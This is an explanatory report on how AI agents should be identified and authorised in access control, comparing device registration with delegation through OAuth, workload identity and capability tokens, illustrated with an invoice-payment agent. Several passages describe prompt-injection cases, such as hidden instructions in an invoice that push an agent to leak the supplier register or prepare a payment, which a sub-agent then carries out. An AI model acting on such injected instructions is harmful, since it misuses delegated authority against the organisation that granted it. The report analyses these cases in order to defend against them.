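# Should AI agents be treated as devices or as principals in access control?

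## How access control works and why AI agents are hard to place in it

Access control is the part of computer security that decides whether a request may go ahead. Every request has a source, such as a clerk or a program; an operation, such as reading or writing; and an object, such as a file or a database. Butler Lampson (2006), in *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, calls this the standard model of the field and divides the work into authentication, which determines where a request came from, and authorization, which decides whether to accept it.

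An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools and services. An organisation that lets one into its mail, files or payment systems has to decide how to classify it. One view is that the organisation should register the agent like a connected device, with a known function and fixed privileges. Another is that it should treat the agent as a delegate that acts with a limited part of some person's authority. On a mixed view, the agent has an identity and baseline rights of its own, separate from anything a person delegates to it.

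### One request to a payment system

Dana is an accounts clerk at an invented company. Dana wants to pay invoice 1187, for €3,200, and opens the company's payment system.

Dana first provides identification by typing a user name, which is only a claim. Authentication tests that claim, here with a password and a code from Dana's phone. The login service then issues a token, a signed and usually short-lived credential that specifies what its holder may do, so Dana doesn't have to log in again for every click. (These tokens are unrelated to the pieces of text that language model engineers call "tokens".) A token's scope is the set of operations it permits. Dana's covers preparing and releasing payments, but nothing in payroll. Many tokens work for whoever presents them, so theft is a constant risk. In September, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology finalised guidelines on protecting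 tokens (NIST, 2026).

Authorization happens when Dana submits the payment form. The request goes to a guard, a component that stands between requesters and the resource. Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* gives simplicity as the reason for separating the guard from the object it protects. The guard verifies the token's signature and expiry and confirms that its scope includes preparing a payment. It then runs a policy check, which compares the request with the company's stored rules to determine, for example, whether Dana's limit is at least €3,200 and whether the invoice matches an order.

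The policy check matters because scopes are often coarse. A "prepare payments" scope, for example, doesn't specify an amount. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. If the credential records only a general permission to send mail, the mail service can correctly validate it and still have no basis for blocking a message to Bob.

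The last step is audit. The guard logs the time, Dana's name, the operation, the amount and its decision, so that someone can later work out what happened and why. Lampson argues that real-world security depends more on police than on locks, and police need a record that names the right party.

All four steps rest on the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should have only the rights the job requires. The main benefit is that accidents and errors do less damage. Dana does not run payroll, so a mistake by Dana cannot alter anyone's salary.

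### Two meanings of "principal"

Lampson's slides for the 2006 lectures set out access rules as a table with columns for principal, operation and object. One row lets a principal called Jones pay invoice 432 on account Q34. Another lets Process 1274, a running program, rewind a tape.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined a principal as the entity in a computer system that receives authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability". The principal holds the rights and is responsible for how they are used. On the shared computers of that period, the system labelled each running program with the identifier of the person who had started it, and that person was responsible for what the program did. However, one person could have more than one principal, and several people could share one. For example, someone might use a second principal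 with fewer rights for everyday work, to guard against accidents.

A principal did not have to be human either, as the row for Process 1274 shows. An office printer with its own network account is also a principal. The distinction between "device" and "principal" is less sharp than it sounds, because an agent that a company registers as a device also gets a row in the rule table. The views differ on where the rights in that row come from, whether they stay fixed, and whose name appears beside each action in the log.

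Lawyers use "principal" for a different party. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, agrees with another, the agent, that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, likewise defines the principal as the person for whom the agent performs services. Both definitions assume that the agent is a person, which software is not. If we still apply the legal terms to Dana and software that works for Dana, Dana is the principal, while in the payment system the principal may be the software. A rule that an agent must "stay within its principal's rights" therefore has two readings. From here on, this report uses "principal" only in the access-control sense and calls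 the person or organisation whose authority an agent exercises the "delegator".

### The agent loop

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe an agent as a hybrid of conventional software and one or more language models, typically with a memory and a set of tools. Some tools only retrieve information. Others change something, for example by writing a file or sending an email. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the parts work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

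1. A person gives the agent a goal. The program around the model puts the goal into a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and its parameters.
2. The model produces output, which is either a final message or a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the arguments for it.
3. If the output is a tool call, the surrounding program carries it out.
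4. The program appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call. According to Bolin, a single turn can include hundreds of calls.

In this design the model only produces text. The surrounding program calls the payment system, using whatever credentials the program holds. The payment system's guard can examine the call and the credentials but not the prompt, which contains the reason for the call. The prompt also mixes instructions with material that the tools have fetched. This makes prompt injection possible, because the model may treat text in an invoice as an order from Dana.

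In conventional software, programmers fix the call paths in advance, so a reviewer can read the code before it runs and list which services it calls and under what conditions. An agent determines its call path at run time, because each call depends on how the model interprets the previous result. *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, draws the same contrast between "predefined code paths" and control that adapts to intermediate results.

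The boundary is not sharp, though. Kim and colleagues place workflows on a scale that runs from simple chatbots, through steps a developer has fixed, to steps the model decides. A product that uses a model only to read the amount off a scanned invoice, and code for everything afterwards, belongs in the middle. A company could register such a product much as it registers a scanner, without much trouble.

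### Dana's invoice agent

Suppose the company sets up an agent at the far end of that scale. It reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and prepares payments of up to €5,000, which a person then releases. Four small sets describe the situation.

| Set | Members |
|---|---|
| T, the agent's tools | read_invoice, read_order, read_supplier, prepare_payment, send_mail |
| D, Dana's rights | read invoices; read orders; read supplier records; change supplier records; prepare payments up to €10,000; release payments up to €10,000; send mail |
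| J, the rights that the job normally needs | read invoices; read orders; read supplier records; prepare payments up to €5,000 |
| R, the company's rules | R1: a payment may not exceed the order it matches. R2: whoever prepares a payment may not release it. R3: no AI agent prepares a payment above €5,000. R4: a second employee confirms every change to a supplier's bank details. |

T and J differ because an agent can have a tool without having permission to use it. The agent has send_mail because it came with the software, but nothing in J allows the agent to use it.

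J is a subset of D, if the right to prepare payments up to €5,000 counts as part of the right to prepare them up to €10,000. The rights in D but not in J are those Dana has and the agent doesn't regularly need: changing supplier records, releasing payments, sending mail, and preparing payments between €5,000 and €10,000. If Dana gives the agent a password, it gets all of these rights. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that people giving agents their personal and work credentials "has quickly become a common pattern".

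Suppose the agent receives two invoices. The first, invoice 1188, is for €2,750 and quotes an order number. The agent reads the invoice, reads the order, looks up the supplier's bank account and prepares the payment. These four calls are all within J, and an ordinary batch program would have made the same ones.

Invoice 1189 is for €4,600 and has no order number. A batch program would have a branch for this case, probably one that puts the invoice on a list for Dana. The agent can choose to search the order database for that supplier and amount, write to the supplier to ask for the number, or stop and tell Dana. The search needs nothing beyond J, but writing to the supplier needs the right to send mail.

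Zhou and Zhang express the condition in set notation. Let Π be the plans that would reach the goal to a sufficient standard, A(π) the permissions that a plan π requires, and G the permissions currently in force. The agent can finish the task within its authority if at least one plan π in Π satisfies

A(π) ⊆ G.

When G = J, the search satisfies the condition, but the letter to the supplier does not. If the search returns two open orders for €4,600, however, it no longer achieves the goal, and the agent's only remaining option within J is to stop and report.

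For the batch program, an administrator can read the code, list the permissions each path uses and set G to their union. Nobody can do that for the agent, because Π depends on what the invoices contain. If G is broad enough for any plan the model might choose, it approaches D and defeats least privilege. If G is as narrow as J, the agent halts on ordinary invoices. Trimming permissions to fit the agent's chosen plan does not solve the problem either. Once the agent has decided to write to the supplier, that plan requires the right to send mail, even if a search would have been enough. Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege must apply when the agent selects a plan, as well as when someone grants permissions for it.

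### What depends on the answer

Under rule R2, how the company classifies an agent can determine whether a payment goes out. Suppose the agent prepares the payment for invoice 1188 and Dana tries to release it. If the agent works under Dana's identity, the payment system records the same principal for both steps and refuses the payment. If the agent works under its own identity, the system records two principals and pays, although only one person has looked at the invoice. The company presumably wrote R2 so that two people would check every payment. To apply the rule as intended, the system needs a record of both which software prepared the payment and whom it was acting for.

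Other decisions depend on the same classification. The company must decide whether the agent's rights are permanent or expire when the week's invoices are done, and whether the agent needs new approval when its language model is replaced. It must also decide who rules on the request if the agent later asks to send email, and who is responsible if a payment goes to the wrong account. If a supplier puts its invoices on a web portal, the supplier may also want a say in whether Dana's software can log in.

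NIST's cybersecurity centre put such questions to the public in February 2026, in a draft concept paper open for comment until 2 April. The paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks whether the data that identify an agent should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether its identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. It also asks how to handle authority that an agent exercises "on behalf of" someone, how to bind an agent's identity to a human one, and how to trace a logged action back to a human authorization. Another question is how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", which is the difficulty with invoice 1189.

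The paper was not wholly neutral. Booth and colleagues proposed a project that would help access systems tell agents from humans and link users' identities to the agents working for them, which would take more than registering each agent as a device. For the time being, the project excluded agents from untrusted sources outside the organisation.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk, reports more than 600 formal responses. Drawing on those comments, NIST took a firmer position in its August post: agents need "their own unique identifiers, credentials, and associated entitlements", tied to the user or system that operates them. This largely settles what name to write in the log, but not how much an agent should be allowed to do. In the same post, NIST warns that agents can try several routes to a goal and use tools or data that nobody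 expected. NIST published a second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), in October. In November, Galluzzo still described the project to demonstrate all this in practice as "planned".

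## Registering an agent as a device with fixed privileges

Companies have long connected devices such as scanners and door locks to their networks, giving each one the rights its known function needs. The device model extends this practice to AI agents. The invoice agent's fixed privileges would be J, the rights that the job normally needs. An administrator would set them once, and they would stay the same regardless of who used the agent or for what task.

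### How a company onboards a device

Suppose Dana's company buys a networked scanner for the accounts office. The IT staff take it through six steps:

1. They enter the scanner in an inventory, with its serial number, location, purpose and owner.
2. They issue it a certificate, a signed file that ties the scanner's name to a cryptographic key that only the scanner holds.
3. They assign it to a network segment, a part of the network with its own entry rules. When the scanner connects, an authentication server checks the certificate and tells the network switch which segment to use.
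4. They list the destinations the scanner may contact, and a firewall blocks the rest.
5. They monitor it, using logs of when and where it connected.
6. When the scanner leaves service, they revoke its certificate, delete its entry and end any open session.

A certificate is more work than a shared Wi-Fi password, but a company can't cut off one machine that uses a shared password without changing the password on all the others (IronWiFi, *Why AI Agents Need Network Identity*). A new device also needs some network access before it can collect its certificate. *EAP defaults for devices that need to onboard* (Dekok and Richardson, 2026) describes a way for an unconfigured device to join a network where staff or software can finish setting it up.

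IronWiFi, which sells network access control, recommends much the same steps for machines that run AI agents. It also warns that retiring a machine takes several separate actions, because deactivating an employee's account doesn't revoke the certificate on that employee's machine or close its live connections.

### A usage profile for the invoice agent

The list of permitted destinations is often the hardest part, because the maker of a scanner knows which servers it needs but the buyer seldom does. In 2019 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued RFC 8520, *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, by Eliot Lear, Ralph Droms and Dan Romascanu. Under this standard, the maker publishes a signed file that lists what the device needs to reach. The device sends the file's address when it joins a network. A component called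 the MUD manager downloads the file, checks the signature and translates the entries into rules for switches and firewalls. If an entry depends on the customer, such as the address of the customer's own document server, the maker leaves a placeholder for a local administrator to fill in.

The reasoning behind the standard is that a thing with one purpose has only a few legitimate patterns of communication, so a network can safely block everything else. A profile of this kind for the invoice agent might look like this:

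| Destination | What the network allows | What the service must enforce itself |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice archive | encrypted connections from the agent | reading only |
| Order database | encrypted connections from the agent | reading only |
| Supplier register | encrypted connections from the agent | reading only |
| Payment system | encrypted connections from the agent | preparing payments up to €5,000; no releases |
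| Language model provider | encrypted connections from the agent | nothing the company controls |
| Everything else, including the mail server | nothing | not applicable |

RFC 8520 covers only the first two columns. A network rule can let the agent connect to the payment system but can't limit a payment to €5,000. The payment system's own guard has to enforce that limit. A device model for agents therefore needs fixed rights inside each service as well as fixed destinations.

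Under this profile, the agent can process invoice 1188, but it can't write to the supplier about the missing order number on invoice 1189. The same restriction prevents the agent from following hidden instructions in an invoice to mail the supplier register to a stranger. It doesn't prevent the agent from following hidden instructions to prepare a payment for goods that never arrived, because that request goes to a permitted destination. To stop such a payment, the company depends on the payment system's check against orders and on the person who releases the payment.

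### From machines to running programs

The US government extended this approach to software in 2019. In Memo M-19-17, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to manage the identities of devices, non-person entities and automated technologies such as software bots and AI. Agencies had to keep each identity distinguishable and auditable, and be able to revoke its credentials. The General Services Administration's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* turned this into a procedure for "digital workers", meaning software that does a task much as a human user would and makes some decisions autonomously. It classes them as non-person entities. An agency assesses the impact the software could have, creates an identity record that includes a sponsor (the named person responsible for it), and then grants access. Apart from the impact assessment, the steps are much the same as for onboarding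 a scanner.

Unlike a scanner, software has no serial number, and a company may run forty copies of a program on Monday and none on Tuesday. The usual solution is workload identity, a verifiable identity issued to a running piece of software instead of a person or a machine. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which turned ten this year, is an open standard for such identities. The programme for SPIFFE's *Community Day 2026* (2026) included a talk by engineers at the payments company Wise, which has run SPIFFE's companion software for years.

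Under SPIFFE, each workload, or running program, has an identifier written like a web address that names the organisation's domain and the workload within it. When the workload starts, a provisioning service checks evidence about it and its environment against the organisation's policy. If the evidence matches, the service issues a short-lived credential and automatically replaces it before it expires. The payment system can then look up "invoice agent" in its rule table as it would a scanner.

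*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies these tools to AI agents. It proposes an "Agent Identity Management System" (AIMS), and its authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. The section "Agents are workloads" classes any software that runs an agent loop as a workload.

Each agent in AIMS has exactly one identifier and at least one credential that proves control of it. Authentication, authorization and monitoring build on the identifier and credentials, mostly through existing standards. AIMS discourages static API keys, which are long-lived secrets that work for anyone who copies them. It also forbids giving the language model access to any credential, so that a prompt injection cannot make the model disclose one.

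AIMS is still a draft. The last version Kasselman and colleagues published independently, number 03, dates from 6 July 2026. According to the minutes of an IETF meeting later that month, several speakers supported the work, two of them co-authors, and one opposed it because it "conflates definition". The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) has since adopted the draft and can still change any part of it. By 9 September, the IETF's document tracker listed version 03 as replaced by the group's own document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

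AIMS supports only half of the device model, despite its heading "Agents are workloads." It describes an agent as software that needs its own managed identity, but it does not endorse fixed rights for the agent. In AIMS, an agent can act on its own behalf, or a user can delegate limited access to it through OAuth, a widely used protocol for letting one application use another. When a user delegates access, the token identifies both the agent and the user, and the service must consider both before it allows anything.

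### What the device model gets right

The best argument for fixed privileges is that they hold however badly the agent reasons. Nobody has to work out whether the model misread Dana's instructions or followed an order in an invoice, because the agent can't reach the mail server in either case. Bu (2026), in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*, a message to the WIMSE mailing list, similarly recommends treating the part of an agent that exchanges text with the model as untrusted and giving the credentials to a separate component that can refuse requests.

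Limits in the network can also stop an agent before it reaches a service, and they can protect an old service that may not recognise agent identities at all. *Use Cases and Requirements for Network Admission of AI Agent Instances* (Shang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that the network restrict where an agent can connect, while each service continues to restrict what the agent can do there. The paper is an individual draft, meaning no IETF group has adopted it.

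Fixed rights also let an auditor estimate the worst case before the agent starts. For the invoice agent, the worst case is a queue of wrongly prepared payments of up to €5,000 each, waiting for a person to release them. The invoices and supplier records it reads may also reach the model's provider. The company can decide in advance whether to accept these risks.

Registration gives the company a complete list of the agents it has admitted and makes them easy to shut down. An administrator stops renewing the invoice agent's credential, and its access ends when the current one expires. If the agent had been using Dana's password, the company would have to change the password and find out what else depended on it. The procedure for retiring agents is less mature, though. Yaron Sheffer, a contributor to the WIMSE group, noted in a June review of AIMS (included in Bu's message) that the draft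 covered issuing and renewing credentials but not withdrawing them. He also wanted the identifiers of retired agents kept available for investigations. Version 03, published a month later, still describes only initial provisioning and renewal.

Most of the other tools already exist. Lombardo, an AIMS co-author, argues in *Assembly Required* that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a gap in its standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, for example, already let customers' software authenticate with workload identities instead of static keys. At a June meeting of the group, Kasselman similarly argued that "AI is software" and that nobody was starting from scratch, according to the minutes (IETF, *WIMSE Interim*, 2026).

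### Tying identity to a chip

An inventory is less useful if anyone can create a thousand new identities with a script. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an individual draft now in its October version, proposes to prevent this with hardware. At the two highest of its five levels of assurance, every identity needs a physical anchor, either a security chip in a computer or a portable token similar to a smart card. The manufacturer vouches for the anchor, and the registry allows at most one identity per anchor, so a thousand identities would require a thousand chips or tokens.

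The lower levels provide only part of that guarantee, or none of it. A virtual chip in a cloud data centre may protect a key well, but the operator can often create another chip. At the bottom level, software can register without any hardware.

Drake's proposal only partly resembles device registration. An agent keeps its identity when its hardware changes, and the identity never expires. Drake deliberately gives no administrator the power to revoke it, although a service can still refuse to deal with the agent. The registry could help the company confirm that it is dealing with the same agent as last month, but it doesn't fix the agent's privileges, which are left for others to set.

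### Several agents on one machine

The device model works poorly when an agent is only one of several programs on a device. Shang and colleagues describe an employee's laptop that runs a personal assistant, a coding agent and an agent for searching company documents, alongside browser automation and ordinary programs. The company has approved some of the agents, and the employee has downloaded others. They all share one network address. The certificate identifies the laptop but not the program that opened a given connection, so an unapproved agent gets the laptop's network permissions. Labels such as process names don't solve this, because the laptop controls them and other software can copy them.

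Another problem is that an approval can outlast the agent that received it. A laptop may stay connected for days, while an agent may exist for a few minutes. A new agent that starts on the same machine would then benefit from the approval the company gave to the earlier one.

IronWiFi concedes the point about shared machines, even though its business is admitting machines to networks. It advises giving agents dedicated hosts with their own certificates and their own network segment. Dana's company could do that for the invoice agent without much trouble, but it would need many hosts to do the same for dozens of short-lived agents.

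Shang and colleagues propose binding each running agent to a piece of network state that other programs can't reuse, such as its own virtual port or encrypted tunnel. The agent would first get just enough connectivity to prove its identity, then wider access. They set out requirements for such a system but don't specify a protocol.

Workload identity avoids the problem if every agent has its own credential. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), by an engineer at Anthropic, reports that this often doesn't happen on platforms that host many agents for one customer. The person who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials for the services it will use, so all the customer's agents share one credential, and the services can't distinguish one agent's actions from another's.

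In an exploratory draft that does not represent Anthropic's position, Carleton proposes that the platform vouch for each agent with a signed statement. The customer's administrator configures a service once to trust the platform. After that, the service must accept agents it has never encountered, and it derives their permissions from properties such as group or role. This puts individual names back in the log, but the service no longer has a complete list of agents in advance, which was one of the main reasons for registering them.

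According to Sheffer's review, workload identity is a good fit for software that an organisation builds and manages itself, but much less so for agents from outside vendors. If the invoice agent runs on a vendor's servers, Dana's company may be unable to check what is running there, install a credential or control when the agent's identity ends.

### Work that does not fit a list

RFC 8520 excludes general-purpose computers because their makers cannot predict what the computers will need to contact. It adds that the method alone does not suit single-purpose devices with very broad communication patterns. Many AI agents are unpredictable in the same way as general-purpose computers. Lombardo, who defends the workload view, acknowledges that an agent "doesn't have a fixed API contract" and chooses its tools while it runs.

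Suppose the company also wants the invoice agent to resolve disputes with suppliers. The agent will need to send mail, search the web and read contracts on a shared drive. Suppliers use many mail providers and websites, so the administrator permits mail to any address and connections to any site. The profile still blocks a few internal systems, but it now also allows the agent to send mail to an attacker.

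Fixed privileges can also permit unacceptable combinations of actions. An agent that may read suppliers' bank details and send suppliers email can send one supplier's bank details to another without exceeding its privileges. Shang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Campus Agent Identification and Scope-Down Access Control* that traditional authorization is generally a poor fit for agents because it assumes stable applications, while agents can chain actions across several systems.

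AIMS leaves much of this open. Under AIMS, an agent would receive a "mission", typically in ordinary language, and translate it into a list of required permissions before asking for access, but how it should do so is outside the draft's scope. Some people in the working group also doubt the premise that agents are workloads. In June, co-chair Justin Richer asked what it means for an agent to look like a workload, and at the July meeting another participant didn't believe that all agents were workloads.

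### One grant and several users

A fixed grant also stays the same no matter who uses the agent. Suppose Milo, a new clerk, may prepare payments of up to €1,000. The company lets both Dana and Milo use the invoice agent, which may prepare payments of up to €5,000. Once the missing order for invoice 1189 has turned up, Milo asks the agent to prepare the €4,600 payment. The payment system checks the amount against the agent's limit in its rule table and accepts the request. Milo has used the agent to prepare a payment that the company does not let Milo prepare directly.

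The company could prevent this by lowering the agent's rights. If D(u) is the set of rights of user u, a fixed grant G gives no user any extra power only when

G ⊆ D(Dana) ∩ D(Milo).

The limit would then be €1,000. The agent could no longer prepare the payments for invoice 1188 (€2,750) or invoice 1189, although Dana may prepare both. Each additional user can only shrink the intersection further. The company could instead register a separate agent for each clerk, with the same rights as that clerk. An administrator would then have to update an agent's entry whenever its clerk's rights changed, and each entry would amount to a delegation from that clerk.

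### Narrow agents for narrow jobs

Defenders of the device model can reply that these are reasons to build narrower agents. An agent that only matches invoices to orders and prepares payments has a short, stable list of destinations, even if nobody can predict the order in which it will use them. It also need not serve any particular clerk. The company can decide that matched invoices below €5,000 are the accounts department's routine work, give the agent the rights for that work, and let it run on every invoice that arrives, so that Milo has no way to direct it.

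This is a good reply for the original invoice agent. Sheffer's review suggests a similar boundary, with workload identity alone as a valid baseline for calls within one organisation that involve no delegation. OAuth would be used only where a service needs to identify whom the agent is acting for.

However, a narrow agent has to stop and hand the case to Dana more often, as with the two open orders for invoice 1189. The company could add a second agent that writes to suppliers and has no access to payments or bank details. Each agent would have a tight profile, but a message from the first to the second could still leak bank details or pass a malicious instruction from an invoice to the agent that can send mail. Shang and colleagues' network draft would let a company approve which agents may contact each other, but would not control the content of permitted messages. For invoice 1189, the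 company would need to restrict the message to a fixed form containing only an invoice number and a supplier number, and have the second agent look up the supplier's address itself.

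## Treating an agent as a delegate of a person

In the delegate model, an agent acts with a limited part of an identified delegator's authority, so what it may do depends on whom it is working for. This model would have stopped the €4,600 payment that Milo used the registered invoice agent to prepare. Milo could do this because the payment system checked the agent's rights and not Milo's.

### Impersonation and delegation

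Dana could let the agent into the payment system by giving it a password or a logged-in browser. The system would then treat every request from the agent as Dana's, which is called impersonation. Under delegation, the agent instead presents proof that it is acting for Dana.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), published by the IETF in 2020 as RFC 8693, gives the standard definitions of impersonation and delegation. An agent that impersonates a person is indistinguishable from that person within the rights it has received. Under delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity, and the service can identify both the agent that is acting and the person it represents.

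A login service can limit impersonation by issuing a token in Dana's name that permits one operation and expires after a minute. That limits the damage, but the log still shows only Dana, so an investigator can't separate Dana's mistakes from the agent's. With delegation, the log shows both names. The company can then apply rule R2 as it meant to, by barring Dana from releasing a payment that the agent prepared on Dana's behalf.

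Agents still commonly impersonate their users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, describes agents that operate a browser by clicking and typing as the user. Services can hardly tell such an agent from its user. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right. The rest run them on shared keys or on credentials inherited from people.

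### The "speaks for" relation

The idea of delegation between programs is much older than AI agents. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) considers a user who logs in to a workstation and runs a program, which then sends a request to a server on another machine. The server receives only a message over a network connection and has to work out who is responsible for it.

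Their solution rests on a relation between principals. A "speaks for" B if a statement from A justifies treating B as having made the same statement. The connection from a terminal speaks for the user sitting at it, and an encryption key speaks for its owner. With the arrow ⇒ for "speaks for", the rule is:

if A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s.

The "speaks for" relation can be chained. If a key speaks for Dana, and Dana speaks for the accounts department, a request signed with the key counts as the department's request.

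A plain "speaks for" relation gives an agent too much authority. If the invoice agent spoke for Dana in this sense, the payment system would have to treat anything from the agent as coming from Dana, which is impersonation again. Lampson and colleagues therefore defined a compound principal, "B for A", for B acting on behalf of A. The company's rule table can have a row for "invoice agent for Dana" that grants fewer rights than the row for Dana.

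To set up this principal, Dana first authorises the agent to act as "invoice agent for Dana", and the agent then accepts. Lampson and colleagues required both steps because both parties contribute to any later request. The agent must also mark each request it makes for Dana, so that it doesn't use her authority by mistake. In Lampson and colleagues' system, a delegation typically lasted about 30 minutes, after which the delegate had to ask for a new one.

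### An on-behalf-of request, step by step

OAuth now provides the usual machinery for delegation on the web. Suppose Dana wants the agent to prepare the payment for invoice 1188:

1. Dana logs in to the company's authorization server, the service that issues tokens. It shows Dana which agent is asking for access and what access it wants. Dana consents, and the server issues a token that represents Dana's authority.
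2. The program around the language model sends the server that token as the "subject token", along with an "actor token" that identifies the agent. A workload identity credential can serve as the actor token. The program also names the service it wants to use and the scope it needs.
3. The server validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for Dana. The subject token can contain a field, may_act, that names the permitted agent. If everything is in order, the server issues a new, short-lived token for the payment system.
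4. The program attaches the new token to its payment request. The payment system makes its usual checks, confirms that the token is meant for it, and reads both names before it applies the company's rules.

A readable version of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "prepare_payment",
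  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "payment", "invoice": 1188, "max_eur": 2750 }
  ],
  "exp": "14:30"
}
```

The first two fields name the issuer and the intended service. The "sub" (subject) field names the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (actor) names the agent. The last field is the expiry, which a real token gives as a number of seconds. The invoice number and amount, which the scope lacks, come from an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests.

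RFC 8693 makes the actor token optional. If the program leaves it out, the only possible result is impersonation. Even when the program includes it, the server can choose whether to put both names in the new token. A company can therefore follow the standard and still have logs that show only Dana. The format also varies between kinds of token, as McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*. This individual IETF draft would give every token separate, consistent fields for the registered software, the authorising person and the current actor.

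### Calculating the agent's authority

A system that has identified both the user and the agent must still determine how much the agent may do. Zhou and Zhang's survey defines a task grant as part of the user's authority, given to an agent under stated conditions and bounded by the organisation's policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains why the organisation's limits need to be specified separately. A user may ask for something the organisation prohibits, and the organisation may install a tool that a particular user has no right to use.

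Together with a ceiling for each agent, these limits give a simple rule. The authority in force, G, is the intersection of four sets:

G = D ∩ M ∩ C ∩ P

D is the delegator's rights and M is the task grant. C is the agent's ceiling, the most the company lets it do for anybody. P is what the company's rules permit.

The intersection makes sense only if each right stands for a set of concrete requests. "Prepare payments up to €10,000" stands for every request to prepare a payment of €10,000 or less, so its intersection with "up to €5,000" is "up to €5,000". The payment system has to evaluate P when a request arrives, because rule R1 depends on the matching order.

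Suppose Dana asks the agent on Monday to process invoices 1188 and 1189 by Friday. The company has set the agent's ceiling at J (the rights the job normally needs) plus the right to send mail to registered suppliers.

| Operation | Dana's rights (D) | Task grant (M) | Agent's ceiling (C) | Company rules (P) | Result (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | all | 1188 and 1189 | all | no limit | 1188 and 1189 |
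| Read orders and supplier records | all | the two suppliers' | all | no limit | the two suppliers' |
| Prepare payments | up to €10,000 | one per invoice, up to its amount | up to €5,000 | up to €5,000 and no more than the order | one per invoice, up to €2,750 and €4,600, if the orders match |
| Send mail | to anyone | none | to registered suppliers | no limit | none |
| Change supplier records | yes | none | none | with a second employee | none |
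| Release payments | up to €10,000 | none | none | not by the preparer | none |

The agent can't yet write to the supplier about the order number missing from invoice 1189. Dana's rights and the agent's ceiling both allow the message, so a small addition to the task grant would let the agent send it, regardless of who at the company has the power to approve that addition.

If Milo gives the agent the same task, only D changes. Both amounts exceed Milo's own limit, so the payment system refuses both payments. Dana keeps full use of the agent.

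### Following authority through two sub-agents

An agent may also pass work to other agents. To find the missing order for invoice 1189, the invoice agent starts a search agent. The search agent then starts a reading agent to extract the text from the scanned invoice.

| Agent | Authority |
|---|---|
| Invoice agent | everything in the last column above |
| Search agent | read invoice 1189; read orders from its supplier |
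| Reading agent | read invoice 1189 |

Authority can only shrink on the way down. This is attenuation, and it follows from applying the intersection again at each step. If Gₙ is one agent's authority, the next agent receives

Gₙ₊₁ = Gₙ ∩ Mₙ₊₁ ∩ Cₙ₊₁,

where Mₙ₊₁ is the grant for the subtask and Cₙ₊₁ is the new agent's ceiling. Gₙ₊₁ is therefore always a subset of Gₙ.

If the scan contains a hidden instruction to prepare a payment, the agent reading it lacks permission to do so. Surapani and colleagues describe what can happen without attenuation. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent sends that instruction to a finance sub-agent without passing on the task's read-only limit. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

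However, attenuation doesn't make the reading agent's output reliable. The reading agent could still report a false order number to the invoice agent, which has the right to prepare payments.

There are two main ways to narrow a token. In the first, the agent uses token exchange to ask the authorization server for a narrower token for its sub-agent. South's OpenID Foundation paper notes that this keeps policy in one place and simplifies revocation, but adds delay. It also needs a server that every agent can reach. According to *AIP* (2026), a proposal for a new agent identity protocol, OAuth gives a token's holder no way to narrow the token independently.

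The second way uses capability tokens, which name a resource and carry the right to use it. With formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the holder can add restrictions to a token without contacting the issuer. *AGENTCAP* (2026) builds a delegation system on this idea. Each agent signs the narrower token it passes on, and the verifier checks the whole chain back to the original issuer, rejecting any token that grants more authority than the one before it. *InterSAGE* (2026) reduces this check to set intersection and signature verification, whereas AIP evaluates a small logic program at every step.

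AGENTCAP also limits the depth of delegation. The company writes a rule for each pair of agent types that may delegate to each other, and each rule sets a maximum depth. With a maximum of two, the reading agent in the example couldn't start another agent. A depth limit is useful even when every step narrows the authority, because each step adds a place where an attacker can get in or the original task can get lost. Surapani and colleagues describe agents that pass on only a partial description of the task, with a credential that identifies the software but not the user.

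### What the standards leave open

RFC 8693 can record a chain of agents. In a token for the reading agent, the "act" field would name the reading agent, with the search agent nested inside it and the invoice agent inside that. AIP's statement that token exchange leaves no record of the chain is therefore too strong, though a server may omit the record. But a service must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". If the company had banned the search agent that morning, the invoice archive could not refuse the request on that ground, even though the token names the search agent.

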